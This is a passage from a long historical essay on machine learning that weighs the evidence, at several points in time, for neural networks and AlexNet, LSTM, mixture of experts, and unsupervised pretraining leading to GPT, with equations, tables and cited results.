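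### The case against neural networks in 1995 and 2008

The revival produced a working product, LeCun's cheque-reading system. At one point it handled more than 10 per cent of all the cheques deposited in the United States, according to a history of the field quoted by Understanding AI. A sceptic in 1995 could still reasonably doubt that the method would lead to general image recognition, because a digit on a cheque is a small, simple image with ten possible answers. The method also failed on larger pictures, roughly as Minsky and Papert had warned in 1988.

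The sceptic could also point out that networks with many layers, from which supporters expected the most impressive results, were the hardest to train. Support vector machines did not have this difficulty. Their training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so two researchers who use the same data and settings get the same answer. Support vector machines had also matched networks on handwritten digits, so choosing them was a reasonable response to the evidence.

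Supporters could answer that networks needed more data and computing power. They were right, but Block had made a similar appeal for patience in 1970, and in 1995 nobody could afford the experiment needed to test this claim. Sceptics did not have to accept the explanation, since supporters could have given it just as easily if they had been wrong about networks.

By 2008, neural networks had gone another 13 years without a breakthrough on photographs, which strengthened the sceptics' case. The Understanding AI article gives a first-hand account of an AI course at Princeton that autumn, where the lecture and the textbook left the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Most specialists in computer vision believed that a good system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. This was hard to dispute with the data they had. Labelled collections usually held tens of thousands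 of images, and with so few examples, a designer's knowledge could replace much of what a network would otherwise have to learn.

For the same reason, those results were weak evidence about what would happen with a million images. Some hints pointed the other way. Fei-Fei Li had built an earlier collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that recognition programs tended to improve with larger and more varied training data. Nvidia had released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. These chips handle many small parallel tasks well, and backpropagation splits easily into such tasks. Hinton's group was also having some success with deep belief nets, which it trained one layer at a time. In 2009 the group used CUDA to train a speech-recognition network, and the quality of the results surprised Hinton. He told a conference of about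 a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards.

A careful reader of this evidence in 2009 might have judged neural networks much more likely to succeed. Backing them would still have been a bet, because the speech result did not show that the method would work on photographs, and the image collection needed to test this was only just ready.

### Li's dataset

Li started from an estimate that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and she wanted a collection of pictures that covered most of them. She was not trying to help neural networks. In 2007, a few months into the project, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. Many colleagues doubted that existing programs could make use of so many pictures.

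Li had planned to pay Princeton undergraduates to check the images, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, cut the time to about two years. The finished ImageNet had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and three people had looked at each image. When Li presented it at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk.

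Li turned part of the ImageNet collection into a contest to attract attention. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and used them to classify new images. The main score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winner used support vector machines and had an error of 28.2 per cent, which Li considered only slightly better than existing work. In 2011 fewer teams entered, another support vector machine won with barely any improvement, and Li was wondering whether she had lost her bet.

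### Why the 2012 result persuaded opponents

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. It won with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The three report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that they got this result by averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. A single network without that extra training had an error of 18.2 per cent, so it would still have beaten the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers, by 8 percentage points.

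AlexNet differed from the networks of the 1990s mainly in scale, but it also used newer methods. Its units turned negative sums into zero, and in a test on a smaller network, units of this kind trained six times faster than older ones that used an S-shaped curve. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. They also used dropout, which switched off half the units in two layers at random during training and kept the network from relying on patterns peculiar to the training images. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

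Opponents could reasonably reply to earlier successes that cheques were an easy case, or that a tie on handwritten digits gave no reason to prefer the method with less theory behind it. The margin in 2012 was more than ten thousand test images, compared with ten on MNIST in the late 1990s. The test also used the kind of photographs that networks were supposed to be unable to handle. Li, who designed it, had no stake in neural networks and thought of them as a museum piece. Support vector machines had won the two previous contests, so it was hard to argue that the rules favoured networks or that the rival method had not had a fair chance.

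The test also forced opponents of neural networks to deal with accuracy. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators at about the same time. They say the reason was that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' account, but if it is accurate, a better score would not have helped LeCun, because the reviewers wanted an explanation of how to see, and a network that learns everything from examples does not supply one. That preference was defensible while hand-designed systems were at least as accurate, but after the 2012 result it meant accepting over 70 per cent more errors.

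Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in Florence in October 2012. LeCun, who already believed in neural networks, stood up afterwards and called it proof. Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, so doubters could try the method, and had predicted that faster chips and larger datasets would improve it further. Within a year or two most of the field had switched to deep networks, which is better evidence than LeCun's remark that opponents accepted the result. By 2015 the error had fallen by another factor of three.

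A reader of the Understanding AI article concluded instead that conventional wisdom had been right, because the parts of AlexNet worked only in combination. That is a good defence of anyone who said in 2008 that neural networks performed poorly on photographs. But according to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most vision researchers of the time held a stronger belief, that a network would never learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone. The reader's argument does not defend that belief, because no experiment had been large enough to support it.

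## LSTM and mixture of experts, two designs adopted decades after publication

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a network design for sequences such as speech. It appeared in 1997, and Google's speech recognition began using it in 2015. Mixture of experts, which splits a network into parts and runs only some of them on each input, dates from 1991 and entered leading language models in the 2020s. Researchers knew of both designs in the years between publication and adoption.

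### Vanishing gradients and the memory cell

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden units' outputs into the next step, so an early input can influence a late answer. Backpropagation treats each step as another layer. A speech recording yields about 100 sets of measurements a second, so an error at the end of a two-second recording has to travel back through about 200 layers to reach the first step.

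At each step back, the calculation multiplies the error by a weight and by the slope of the unit's output curve. If the product is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the error (0.9¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 steps, and training barely changes how the network handles the early input. If the product is 1.1, the error grows almost 14,000-fold and the weights swing wildly. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed both cases in his 1991 diploma thesis. Researchers call the shrinking case the vanishing gradient problem.

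Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explain in *Long Short-Term Memory* why the obvious remedies, larger weights and bigger training steps, fail. The common S-shaped activation function has a slope of at most 0.25, so the error shrinks along any chain of connections with weights below 4. Larger weights push units onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Bigger training steps magnify the corrections from recent inputs just as much as those from distant ones.

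Their solution was a memory cell, a unit that connects to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and has no curve in the loop. The error is multiplied by 1 at every step, and 1¹⁰⁰ is still 1. The cell's state s at time t is

s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t),

where g(t) is the new information and i(t) is the input gate, a number between 0 and 1. The cell passes on o(t) × h(s(t)), where h keeps the output within a fixed range and o(t) is the output gate.

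Without gates, the same incoming weight would have to admit a useful input at one moment and keep out noise at the next, and training would pull it in opposite directions. An input gate near 0 protects what the cell has stored. An output gate near 0 stops the stored value from disturbing the rest of the network before that value is needed. The network learns when to open each gate. The 1997 cell could only add to its contents. Felix Gers, who worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory, later contributed a forget gate, which lets a cell clear its contents.

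### Benchmarks that random guessing could solve

By the mid-1990s, several groups had proposed methods for long sequences and compared them on a few standard problems. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, showed that many of these problems were too easy because they could be solved without any learning. Their program set all the weights at random, tested the network, and repeated this until a network classified every training sequence correctly.

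In the "2-sequence" problem, the first number in a sequence determines the answer and the rest is noise, so the network only has to remember one number. Parity is the odd-or-even task from *Perceptrons*, applied to a sequence. In the Tomita problems, the network must decide whether a string of symbols obeys a simple rule. The counts below come from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Bridging Long Time Lags by Weight Guessing and "Long Short Term Memory"*.

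| Problem | Lowest count cited for an earlier method | Average number of random guesses, best network tried |
|---|---|---|
| 2-sequence | 2,900 | 718 |
| Parity | 3,400 | 250 |
| Tomita 1 | 23,000 | 182 |
| Tomita 2 | 77,000 | 1,511 |
| Tomita 4 | 46,000 | 13,833 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because checking one guess can take up to 100 sequences. A program can, however, drop a bad guess at its first mistake. The networks found by guessing also had to handle sequences of 500 to 600 steps, longer than in most of the earlier studies, and they classified every test sequence correctly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not recommend guessing as a method. Guessing worked because the networks were small and many settings of their weights solved the problem.

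A researcher who chose between these methods in 1995 by their published scores was therefore relying on tests that could not distinguish a good method from a useless one. That supports the symmetry view, since the field had benchmarks but still had to depend on judgment. On the other hand, anyone with a computer could easily have found the flaw earlier.

LSTM was then tested on harder problems. In the adding problem, a network reads a long list of random numbers and must then give the sum of the two that are marked. On lists of about 1,000 steps, LSTM needed an average of 853,000 training sequences, after which it got about one in 2,560 test sequences wrong. Neither guessing nor any other recurrent method Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew of could solve this problem in a reasonable time.

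The 1997 paper used only artificial data, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left speech and music for future work. They also conceded that LSTM could not easily compute the exclusive-or of two widely separated inputs, because remembering only one of them does not reduce the error. Sceptics could also cite their introduction, which said that existing recurrent methods had no clear practical advantage over an ordinary network given a fixed window of recent inputs. LSTM might have been an exception, but nobody had yet shown this on real recordings.

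### Stories of rejection, and the years of success

Hochreiter told Analytics India Magazine that the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS, rejected the LSTM work in 1995. "Looking back, nobody was interested," he said. The documents are consistent with a rejection but do not prove one. In the 1997 paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thank anonymous referees for comments on a 1995 version, so that version was reviewed before the journal published the final one. The technical report *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996, no. 207-95) had reached its third version by December 1996. Unlike that version, the published abstract describes the data and the hardest tasks as artificial, which fairly limits the claim, whether or not a referee asked for the change.

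NIPS may have rejected LSTM in 1995, but about a year later it accepted the random-guessing paper, which has LSTM in its title, for its 1996 proceedings. *LSTM*, an online essay, says that *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the LSTM journal paper, but cites no document for this. It also says the paper was "buried" in a second-tier journal. That journal, *Neural Computation*, had published the first mixture-of-experts paper six years earlier. The documented history is ordinary publication followed by slow adoption.

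Most accounts of LSTM's adoption also come from its inventors. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Long Short-Term Memory*, Schmidhuber dates the turning point to 2009, when his student Alex Graves won handwriting-recognition contests with LSTM. Graves was also lead author of the 2006 paper on connectionist temporal classification, a training method that doesn't require people to mark where each letter or sound begins. Google used LSTM trained with this method for speech recognition on Android phones from 2015, and put LSTM at the core of Google Translate in 2016. Schmidhuber adds that by then LSTM accounted for more than a quarter of the computing power Google's data centres used to run trained networks.

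That last figure needs a source inside Google, but the company's researchers confirm that LSTM had become the standard. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best previously published results on a large language modelling test came from models with stacked LSTM layers.

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in the same year. An LSTM has to finish one step before it starts the next. A Transformer lets every position in a text draw directly on the others, so training can process a whole passage at once, and information from the first word no longer has to be preserved through 100 steps to reach the last. The GPT models, from 2018 onwards, were Transformers. LSTMs kept some important uses for a while, including in DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft player, but Transformers replaced them in language processing within a few years of LSTMs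 becoming the leading method there.

### Mixture of experts from 1991 to 2017

A single network trained on several different tasks tends to learn slowly, because weight changes that help with one task interfere with another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed using several small networks, the experts, and a further network, the gate, which decides how much to rely on each. In earlier versions the experts' outputs were blended and each expert learned to correct the others' mistakes, so many of them took part in every case. The 1991 version instead scored each expert on its own answer:

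E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²,

where d is the correct output, oᵢ is expert i's output and pᵢ is the probability that the gate picks it. An expert that does better than average on a case gains responsibility for similar cases. (A logarithmic variant of this error trained better, and the experiments used that.)

The test was to tell four vowels apart, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight experts got 90 per cent of the test cases right, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but they needed only about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for the ordinary networks. Jacobs and colleagues also found that the gate used only two or three of the experts. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton got consistently better results on new data in a harder vowel task.

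Nothing in this evidence suggested a use in giant language models. Every expert ran on every training case, so the design saved no computation per case. Over the next two decades, researchers built mixtures out of support vector machines and various statistical models, but the mixture was usually the whole system. In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers in a deep network and suggested that it could leave most of the experts switched off.

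This joined the design to an older hope called conditional computation. A network's capacity to absorb information depends on how many weights it has, but normally every weight adds to the cost of every input. If each input used only a small part of the network, developers could add weights almost for free. Shazeer and colleagues, a group at Google that included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of 1991, wrote the output of such a layer as

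y = Σ Gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its share of the total. The gate gives every expert a score hᵢ, keeps the k highest, and sets

Gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ),

with j running over the k experts it kept. The other shares are zero. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the computer never runs the other two. Researchers call this top-k routing.

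No earlier work on conditional computation had produced a large improvement, and Shazeer and colleagues gave five reasons. First, graphics chips are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program. Second, they need large batches to work efficiently, and routing splits each batch up. With 1,024 examples and 256 experts, if each example goes to four experts, each expert gets only about 16 examples. Third, moving data between chips is slow, since a cluster's computing power can be thousands of times greater than the capacity of its network. Fourth, some schemes needed extra penalties in training to control which parts switched on. Fifth, researchers had tested the idea on at most 600,000 labelled images, which can hardly supply enough information to train billions of weights.

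The group pooled the batches from all its machines, so that each expert received more examples, and made each expert do more arithmetic for every number sent to it. It also used 829 million words of news text. The gate still kept choosing the same few experts, which got more training, improved, and were chosen even more often. The group corrected this by adding random noise to the gate's scores and penalizing uneven use.

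A model with 4,096 experts had 24 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word) than models without experts that used roughly equal computation per word. A control with four experts, all always on, did no better than the models without experts, which suggests that the gain came from the extra weights. The largest model in the paper had 137 billion weights, and its experts were between LSTM layers.

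### Why the 2017 result did not settle the matter

Four years later the design was still uncommon. The *'MoE NN' directory*, one website's running list of work on the subject, has eight entries dated 2012 to 2019 and 17 dated 2021. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) blamed complexity, communication overhead and unstable training. They also pointed out that dense models, which use all their weights on every input, kept improving as they grew, which left few people with a reason to try anything else. Chips and software had also developed to suit dense models.

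"Switch Transformers" (2021) simplified the design by routing each token, a word or part of a word, to a single expert. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and his co-authors had conjectured that a gate could not learn unless it compared at least two experts. The 2021 experiments supported their general approach but showed that one expert was enough and gave better results for the same training time.

To keep the experts evenly used, the team added a penalty of

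α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the gate gives it, and α is a small constant, here 0.01. With four experts used equally, N × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with certainty, it is 4.

In one comparison, a Switch model took 63 hours to reach the same quality that T5-Large, a dense model, reached in 131 hours on the same hardware. But the Switch version that did the most computation per token was sometimes unstable, and the team stopped training it early. After training on about half as much text as the largest T5 model, it scored 87.5 on a set of language-understanding tests, while that T5 model scored 89.3. A developer who could afford only one expensive training run in 2021 could reasonably have chosen a dense model.

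By the end of 2024 that choice was much harder to defend. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any token. The router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and shared experts also process every token. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4o. The final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. The company never had to repeat part of the run, which counters the old complaint about unstable training.

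DeepSeek also changed the balancing method, because a strong penalty can push tokens towards experts that suit them less well. The new method gives each expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their outputs get. After each training step, the program slightly lowers the bonus for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. A very small penalty remains as a safeguard.

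The table compares the total number of weights in several models with the number each token uses. The Mixtral figures are from *Assembly of Experts* (2025). The first three figures in the last column are estimated from the amount of computation each model does.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-budget model of Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | 4.3 billion | about 9 million | 0.2% |
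| Switch-C, 2021 | 1.6 trillion | about 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
| Switch-XXL, 2021 | 395 billion | about 11 billion | 3% |
| Mixtral, 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |

The early models used the smallest share of their weights for each token. Fedus and colleagues had already noticed that Switch-C, with four times as many weights as Switch-XXL, predicted text about as well but did worse at answering questions about a passage, scoring 87.7 against 89.6. Computation per token apparently mattered as well as the number of weights, and later models use a larger share of their weights than Switch-C did.

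*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design back through Mixtral and a 2020 Google translation system, and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was not a sudden development. Its description of the experts as specialists in subjects such as maths or coding is misleading, because the router chooses experts separately for each token and nobody assigns them subjects. In the 2017 models, the experts tended to specialise by grammar and meaning.

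Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both from 2025, also use mixture of experts, so the design is well established among leading open models. The evidence is weaker for the strongest closed models of 2026 because companies seldom publish such details. Theory still lags behind practice. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites both the 1991 paper and the DeepSeek-V3 report.

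### What each design was missing

LSTM was a fairly clear case of a premature idea. Hochreiter showed in 1991 why ordinary recurrent networks would fail on long sequences, and anyone could check the algebra. LSTM's memory cell fixed that fault, and later successes in speech and translation depended on the cell. But LSTM still needed cheaper computing, the forget gate and a way to train on unsegmented recordings. Schmidhuber's rule of thumb is that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, which implies that it became about 250 times cheaper between 1997 and 2009. At that rate, an experiment that took one day in 2009 would have taken most of a year on equally expensive equipment in 1997. A determined funder might have brought the handwriting results forward by a few years, but probably not by ten.

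Mixture of experts is a bet that proved right for a different reason. Its inventors wanted less interference between tasks and faster learning, but it succeeded because it reduced the computation that very large models need, a purpose the 1991 paper does not mention. Researchers in 1991 lacked large text collections, fast links between chips, and a reason to want billions of weights. Someone who backed the design then because of the vowel results had no evidence about its eventual use, and the credit for foreseeing that use belongs mainly to the people who connected it with conditional computation.

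If the bet was the one its inventors described, LSTM succeeded, even though a better method for language later displaced it. They claimed that a network could learn across more than 1,000 steps, and hoped to apply it to speech. Both came true. LSTM's principle of preserving error as it passes back through the network has also lasted in another form. Each expert layer in DeepSeek-V3 adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input, so error can pass back through that copy at full strength, much as it does in an LSTM memory cell.

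Anyone who bet in 2016 that LSTM would remain the best design for language, with Google's products as evidence, lost quickly. Hochreiter has since made a new bet on xLSTM, an updated version. In the Analytics India Magazine interview, he called it much better than GPT, though he was working only with small datasets. By the 2025 podcast interview *Sepp Hochreiter*, he was recommending it particularly for robotics and industrial simulation. ML Anthology's *Hochreiter, Sepp* lists 2025 papers that apply xLSTM to biological and chemical sequences and speed up recurrent networks on modern chips. The success of the 1997 design is little help in predicting whether this newer work will catch on, because xLSTM has to compete with Transformers, while the original only had to beat recurrent networks that could not retain information over long sequences.

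## Unsupervised pretraining, from deep belief nets to GPT

In 2006, researchers took up unsupervised pretraining, which uses unlabelled data, as a way to make deep networks trainable. By about 2014 they had dropped it for most image recognition, but it returned in language, and in 2018 it was the first stage in training OpenAI's GPT. Supporters can describe this history as one successful bet on unlabelled data, but a sceptic can answer that the 2006 method did not last and a different one succeeded.

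### Training a deep belief net one layer at a time

A deep belief net has several hidden layers and can generate images as well as recognise them. Its hidden units stand for possible causes of the pattern in the pixels. To train the net, a program has to work out which causes were probably present in each image. This is hard because the program cannot judge each cause separately, and with hundreds of hidden units there are far too many combinations to check. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gives the example of a house that suddenly jumps. An earthquake or a truck hitting it could explain the jump, but both are rare, so someone who learns of an earthquake has little reason to suspect a truck as well.

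Their method trains two layers at a time. Each pair forms a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which every visible unit connects to every hidden unit but units in the same layer do not connect. Hidden unit j turns on with probability

P(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cⱼ − Σ wᵢⱼvᵢ)),

where vᵢ is the state of visible unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two and cⱼ is a constant for the unit. The same weights, used in reverse, turn the hidden states into a reconstruction of the image. Training then changes each weight in proportion to

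⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for real images − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for reconstructions,

where the brackets mean how often the two units are on together. If that is 60 per cent of the time for real images and 40 per cent for reconstructions, the weight rises in proportion to 0.2. For handwritten digits, the full procedure had five steps:

1. Train a machine with 500 hidden units on the 784 pixels of each image.
2. Freeze its weights and run every training image through it, which gives 500 new numbers per image.
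3. Train a second machine with 500 hidden units on those numbers, and freeze it too.
4. Train a third machine, with 2,000 hidden units, on the second machine's output together with ten units for the digit labels.
5. Adjust all the layers together.

The first four steps took a few hours per layer and gave an error rate of 2.49 per cent on the MNIST test digits. With the fifth step, training took about a week in all and the error fell to 1.25 per cent. On the same version of MNIST, in which a method gets no information about which pixels are neighbours, a support vector machine had an error of 1.4 per cent and the best ordinary network 1.51 per cent. The new network made 15 fewer errors than the support vector machine on the 10,000 test images. Networks that used the layout of the pixels and extra, distorted training images had already reached 0.4 per cent. The 1.25 per cent result was impressive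 mainly because the network had three hidden layers, at a time when most researchers thought deep networks were too hard to train.

Other groups soon used layer-by-layer training to set the starting weights of ordinary networks, then trained them with backpropagation. The usual explanation for why this helped was that deep networks with random starting weights got stuck at poor settings, and pretraining gave them a better starting point.

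Hinton and colleagues also argued that images give a network much more information to learn from than labels do. A digit's label picks out one of ten possibilities, which is about 3.3 bits. An image of 784 black or white pixels can carry up to 784 bits, though far fewer in practice because neighbouring pixels tend to match. A network that learns to model the images can therefore have more weights without simply memorising its examples. They added that methods trained only to predict labels did better only on tasks where nobody could learn a good model of the data, and that Moore's law, the steady growth in chip power, was reducing the number of such tasks. Their experiment did not test this argument, because every image they used for pretraining also had a label.

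### Why pretraining helped

By 2010 the best systems for many tasks used pretraining, but nobody was sure why it worked. If it helped optimization, a pretrained network should reach a lower error on its training examples. If it acted as a regularizer, a restriction that stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely, the training error should be higher and the error on new examples lower.

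Erhan, Bengio and colleagues set out to separate these explanations in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, using up to 400 random starts for each design. With two hidden layers, the average test error was 1.77 per cent without pretraining and 1.37 per cent with it. Pretrained networks improved with depth up to four layers, while networks without pretraining got worse beyond two layers and could not be trained at all with five.

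A control experiment ruled out the simplest explanation, that pretraining just made the starting weights a better size. The group drew random weights with the same spread of values as the pretrained ones and got an error of 1.69 per cent, so most of the gain depended on how the weights fitted together. In networks with large layers, pretraining raised the training error and lowered the test error, as a regularizer would. It also made networks with small layers worse. Better optimization is a hard way to explain that result, but regularization restricts a network, which could easily hurt a small one with little capacity to spare.

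Regularizers normally matter less as training data grows, so the group next generated 10 million distorted digits, enough that a network never had to see the same one twice. The pretrained networks kept their advantage, which complicated the regularization account. In one test, a pretrained network also had a lower error on the examples it had trained on, which points to better optimization. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the earliest examples push a network into a region of weight settings that it never leaves, and that pretraining puts it in a good one. They used only one random start per design in this part of the study, and warned that other datasets might lead to other conclusions.

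Someone who read this carefully in 2010 could reasonably have expected pretraining to remain useful however many labels researchers collected. For image recognition, that expectation proved wrong within about four years, probably because the experiments had kept the S-shaped units that made deep networks hard to train.

### How image recognition stopped needing it

AlexNet used rectified units, which pass the error signal back at full strength whenever they are on, whereas S-shaped units shrink it. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it "an unexpected and pleasant surprise" that such units made deep networks easy to train without layer-by-layer pretraining. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) also credits carefully scaled random starting weights, better optimization methods and specialised network designs, though it reports that pretraining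 still gave some advantage. Dropout was a strong regularizer, and ImageNet supplied over a million labels.

AlexNet did not use unsupervised pretraining, and its success did more than any other result to make the method look unnecessary. But Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they had left it out to keep their experiments simple, and that they expected it to help.

Two years later, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, wrote that pretraining had "recently fallen out of favor" and measured when it still helped. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and varied the number of labelled images. With 50 unlabelled images for each labelled one, pretraining added 4.09 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 2.67 for shifted and flipped copies of the images and 0.59 for dropout. With equal numbers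 of unlabelled and labelled images, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. Pretraining was therefore unlikely to help on a large labelled collection such as ImageNet.

Sander Dieleman, who had won a contest to classify galaxies, reached a similar conclusion in a comment reprinted in FastML's *Deep learning these days*. He thought pretraining had solved two problems, weak error signals and poor results on new examples, which rectified units and dropout now solved in other ways. FastML added that unsupervised learning will find some way to describe the data, but not necessarily the one a task needs.

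In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues accepted that supervised learning had overshadowed unsupervised learning, but they expected unsupervised learning to become much more important in the long run. They argued that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, not by being told the name of every object. They gave no date for this forecast, which went against the trend of the previous three years.

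### Next-word prediction

If uᵢ is the word at position i in a text and the model sees the k words before it, training for next-word prediction maximises

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁).

A model that gives the correct word a probability of 0.25 scores −1.39 for that word, using natural logarithms. Raising the probability to 0.5 improves the score to −0.69. Backpropagation trains all the layers together, replacing the layer-by-layer procedure.

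Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, compared next-word prediction with training a network to read a whole text and then reproduce it. Each method set the starting weights of an LSTM, which then learned to classify documents. On IMDB film reviews, the error was 13.5 per cent without pretraining, 7.64 per cent with next-word prediction (8.98 in the paper's text) and 7.24 per cent with reproduction. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction did less well because it only taught the network to look a few words ahead. Next-word prediction was slightly better on one of their other tests, but researchers in 2015 still had some reason to choose reproduction, even though next-word prediction later became standard.

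Pretraining still helped partly by making training easier, since an LSTM without it broke down when made larger. The amount of unlabelled text also mattered. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining on the task's own small dataset left the error at 20.3 per cent. Adding IMDB reviews cut it to 18.6 per cent, and using 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut it to 16.7 per cent.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, which took a month on four graphics processors. They then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative with 91.8 per cent accuracy, while the previous best, a combination of 30 models, reached 90.2 per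 cent. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough to beat all earlier results. The network must have learned something about sentiment from the unlabelled reviews, because it never trained on labels itself and so easier supervised training cannot explain the gain.

Most of that knowledge was in one unit. A threshold on its value alone classified IMDB reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, and when the group fixed the unit at its positive setting, the model wrote positive reviews. But the method did poorly on text unlike product reviews, which in 2017 was a fair reason to doubt that it would be useful more widely. On Yelp reviews of businesses, it was slightly worse than a linear classifier that counted short phrases, and increasing the labelled data 10,000-fold improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

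GPT overcame much of that objection a year later. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly trained it on each of 12 tasks. The model set new records on nine of them, often beating models designed for that task. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a story rose from 77.6 to 86.5 per cent. GPT did worse than an earlier model on one small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 56 per cent against 61.7 per cent.

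The paper also compared GPT with the same network trained only on labelled data. GPT averaged 74.7 on eight tests with pretraining and 59.9 without. An LSTM with the same pretraining scored 69.1, so pretraining contributed more than the new design did. GPT could also do some tasks with no labelled examples. To classify a review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining. GPT-2 and GPT-3 later took this approach much further.

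### One bet or two

The two kinds of pretraining have a common outline, but they solved largely different problems.

| | Layer-by-layer pretraining | Next-word pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Model the input, one layer at a time | Predict the next word or character, all layers together |
| Typical data | Often the same images used for the labelled task | Far more text than the labelled task provides |
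| Main benefit claimed at first | A starting point from which deep networks could train | Easier training and better results on new text |
| Main benefit later | Little, once rectified units, dropout and large labelled datasets were available | Knowledge of language that the labels could not supply |
| Result without it | Five-layer networks failed to train on MNIST | GPT's average score was 15 points lower |

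The 2006 supporters' best argument is the one about information, which does not depend on training one layer at a time. It applies well to language, where labels are scarce and raw text is plentiful. The 82 million Amazon reviews outnumbered the labelled film-review sentences by about 12,000 to one. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) proves, for a broad class of methods, that pretraining helps when unlabelled examples greatly outnumber labelled ones and the full task is more complex than the part that must be learned from labels. Bengio and colleagues also support this argument, writing that the effect on optimization is now "much less relevant" but that the effect on generalization, meaning performance on new examples, has proved very important, especially for language. They are judging their own bet, but the experiments of 2010 had already pointed to generalization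 as the main benefit.

The argument against crediting this bet is that "unlabelled data will turn out to be useful" could hardly have been proved wrong. The claim specified no deadline, task or method, so its supporters could treat the success of labelled data in 2012 as a delay. Unlabelled data is so abundant that some method was likely to exploit it eventually, and people remember forecasts that appear to have come true. Language researchers also had their own reasons to try using it. By 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston were using unlabelled text to improve language systems, and pretrained word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, later became common. A laboratory could plausibly have reached GPT without deep belief nets, though the GPT paper cites them as early work on pretraining.

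How much credit a supporter deserves therefore depends on the reason they gave. The claim that deep networks would not train without pretraining was right for a few years, and the pretrained speech networks of 2009 helped revive interest in the field. But that claim stopped being true once better units arrived. The argument that labels carry too little information still held in 2018.

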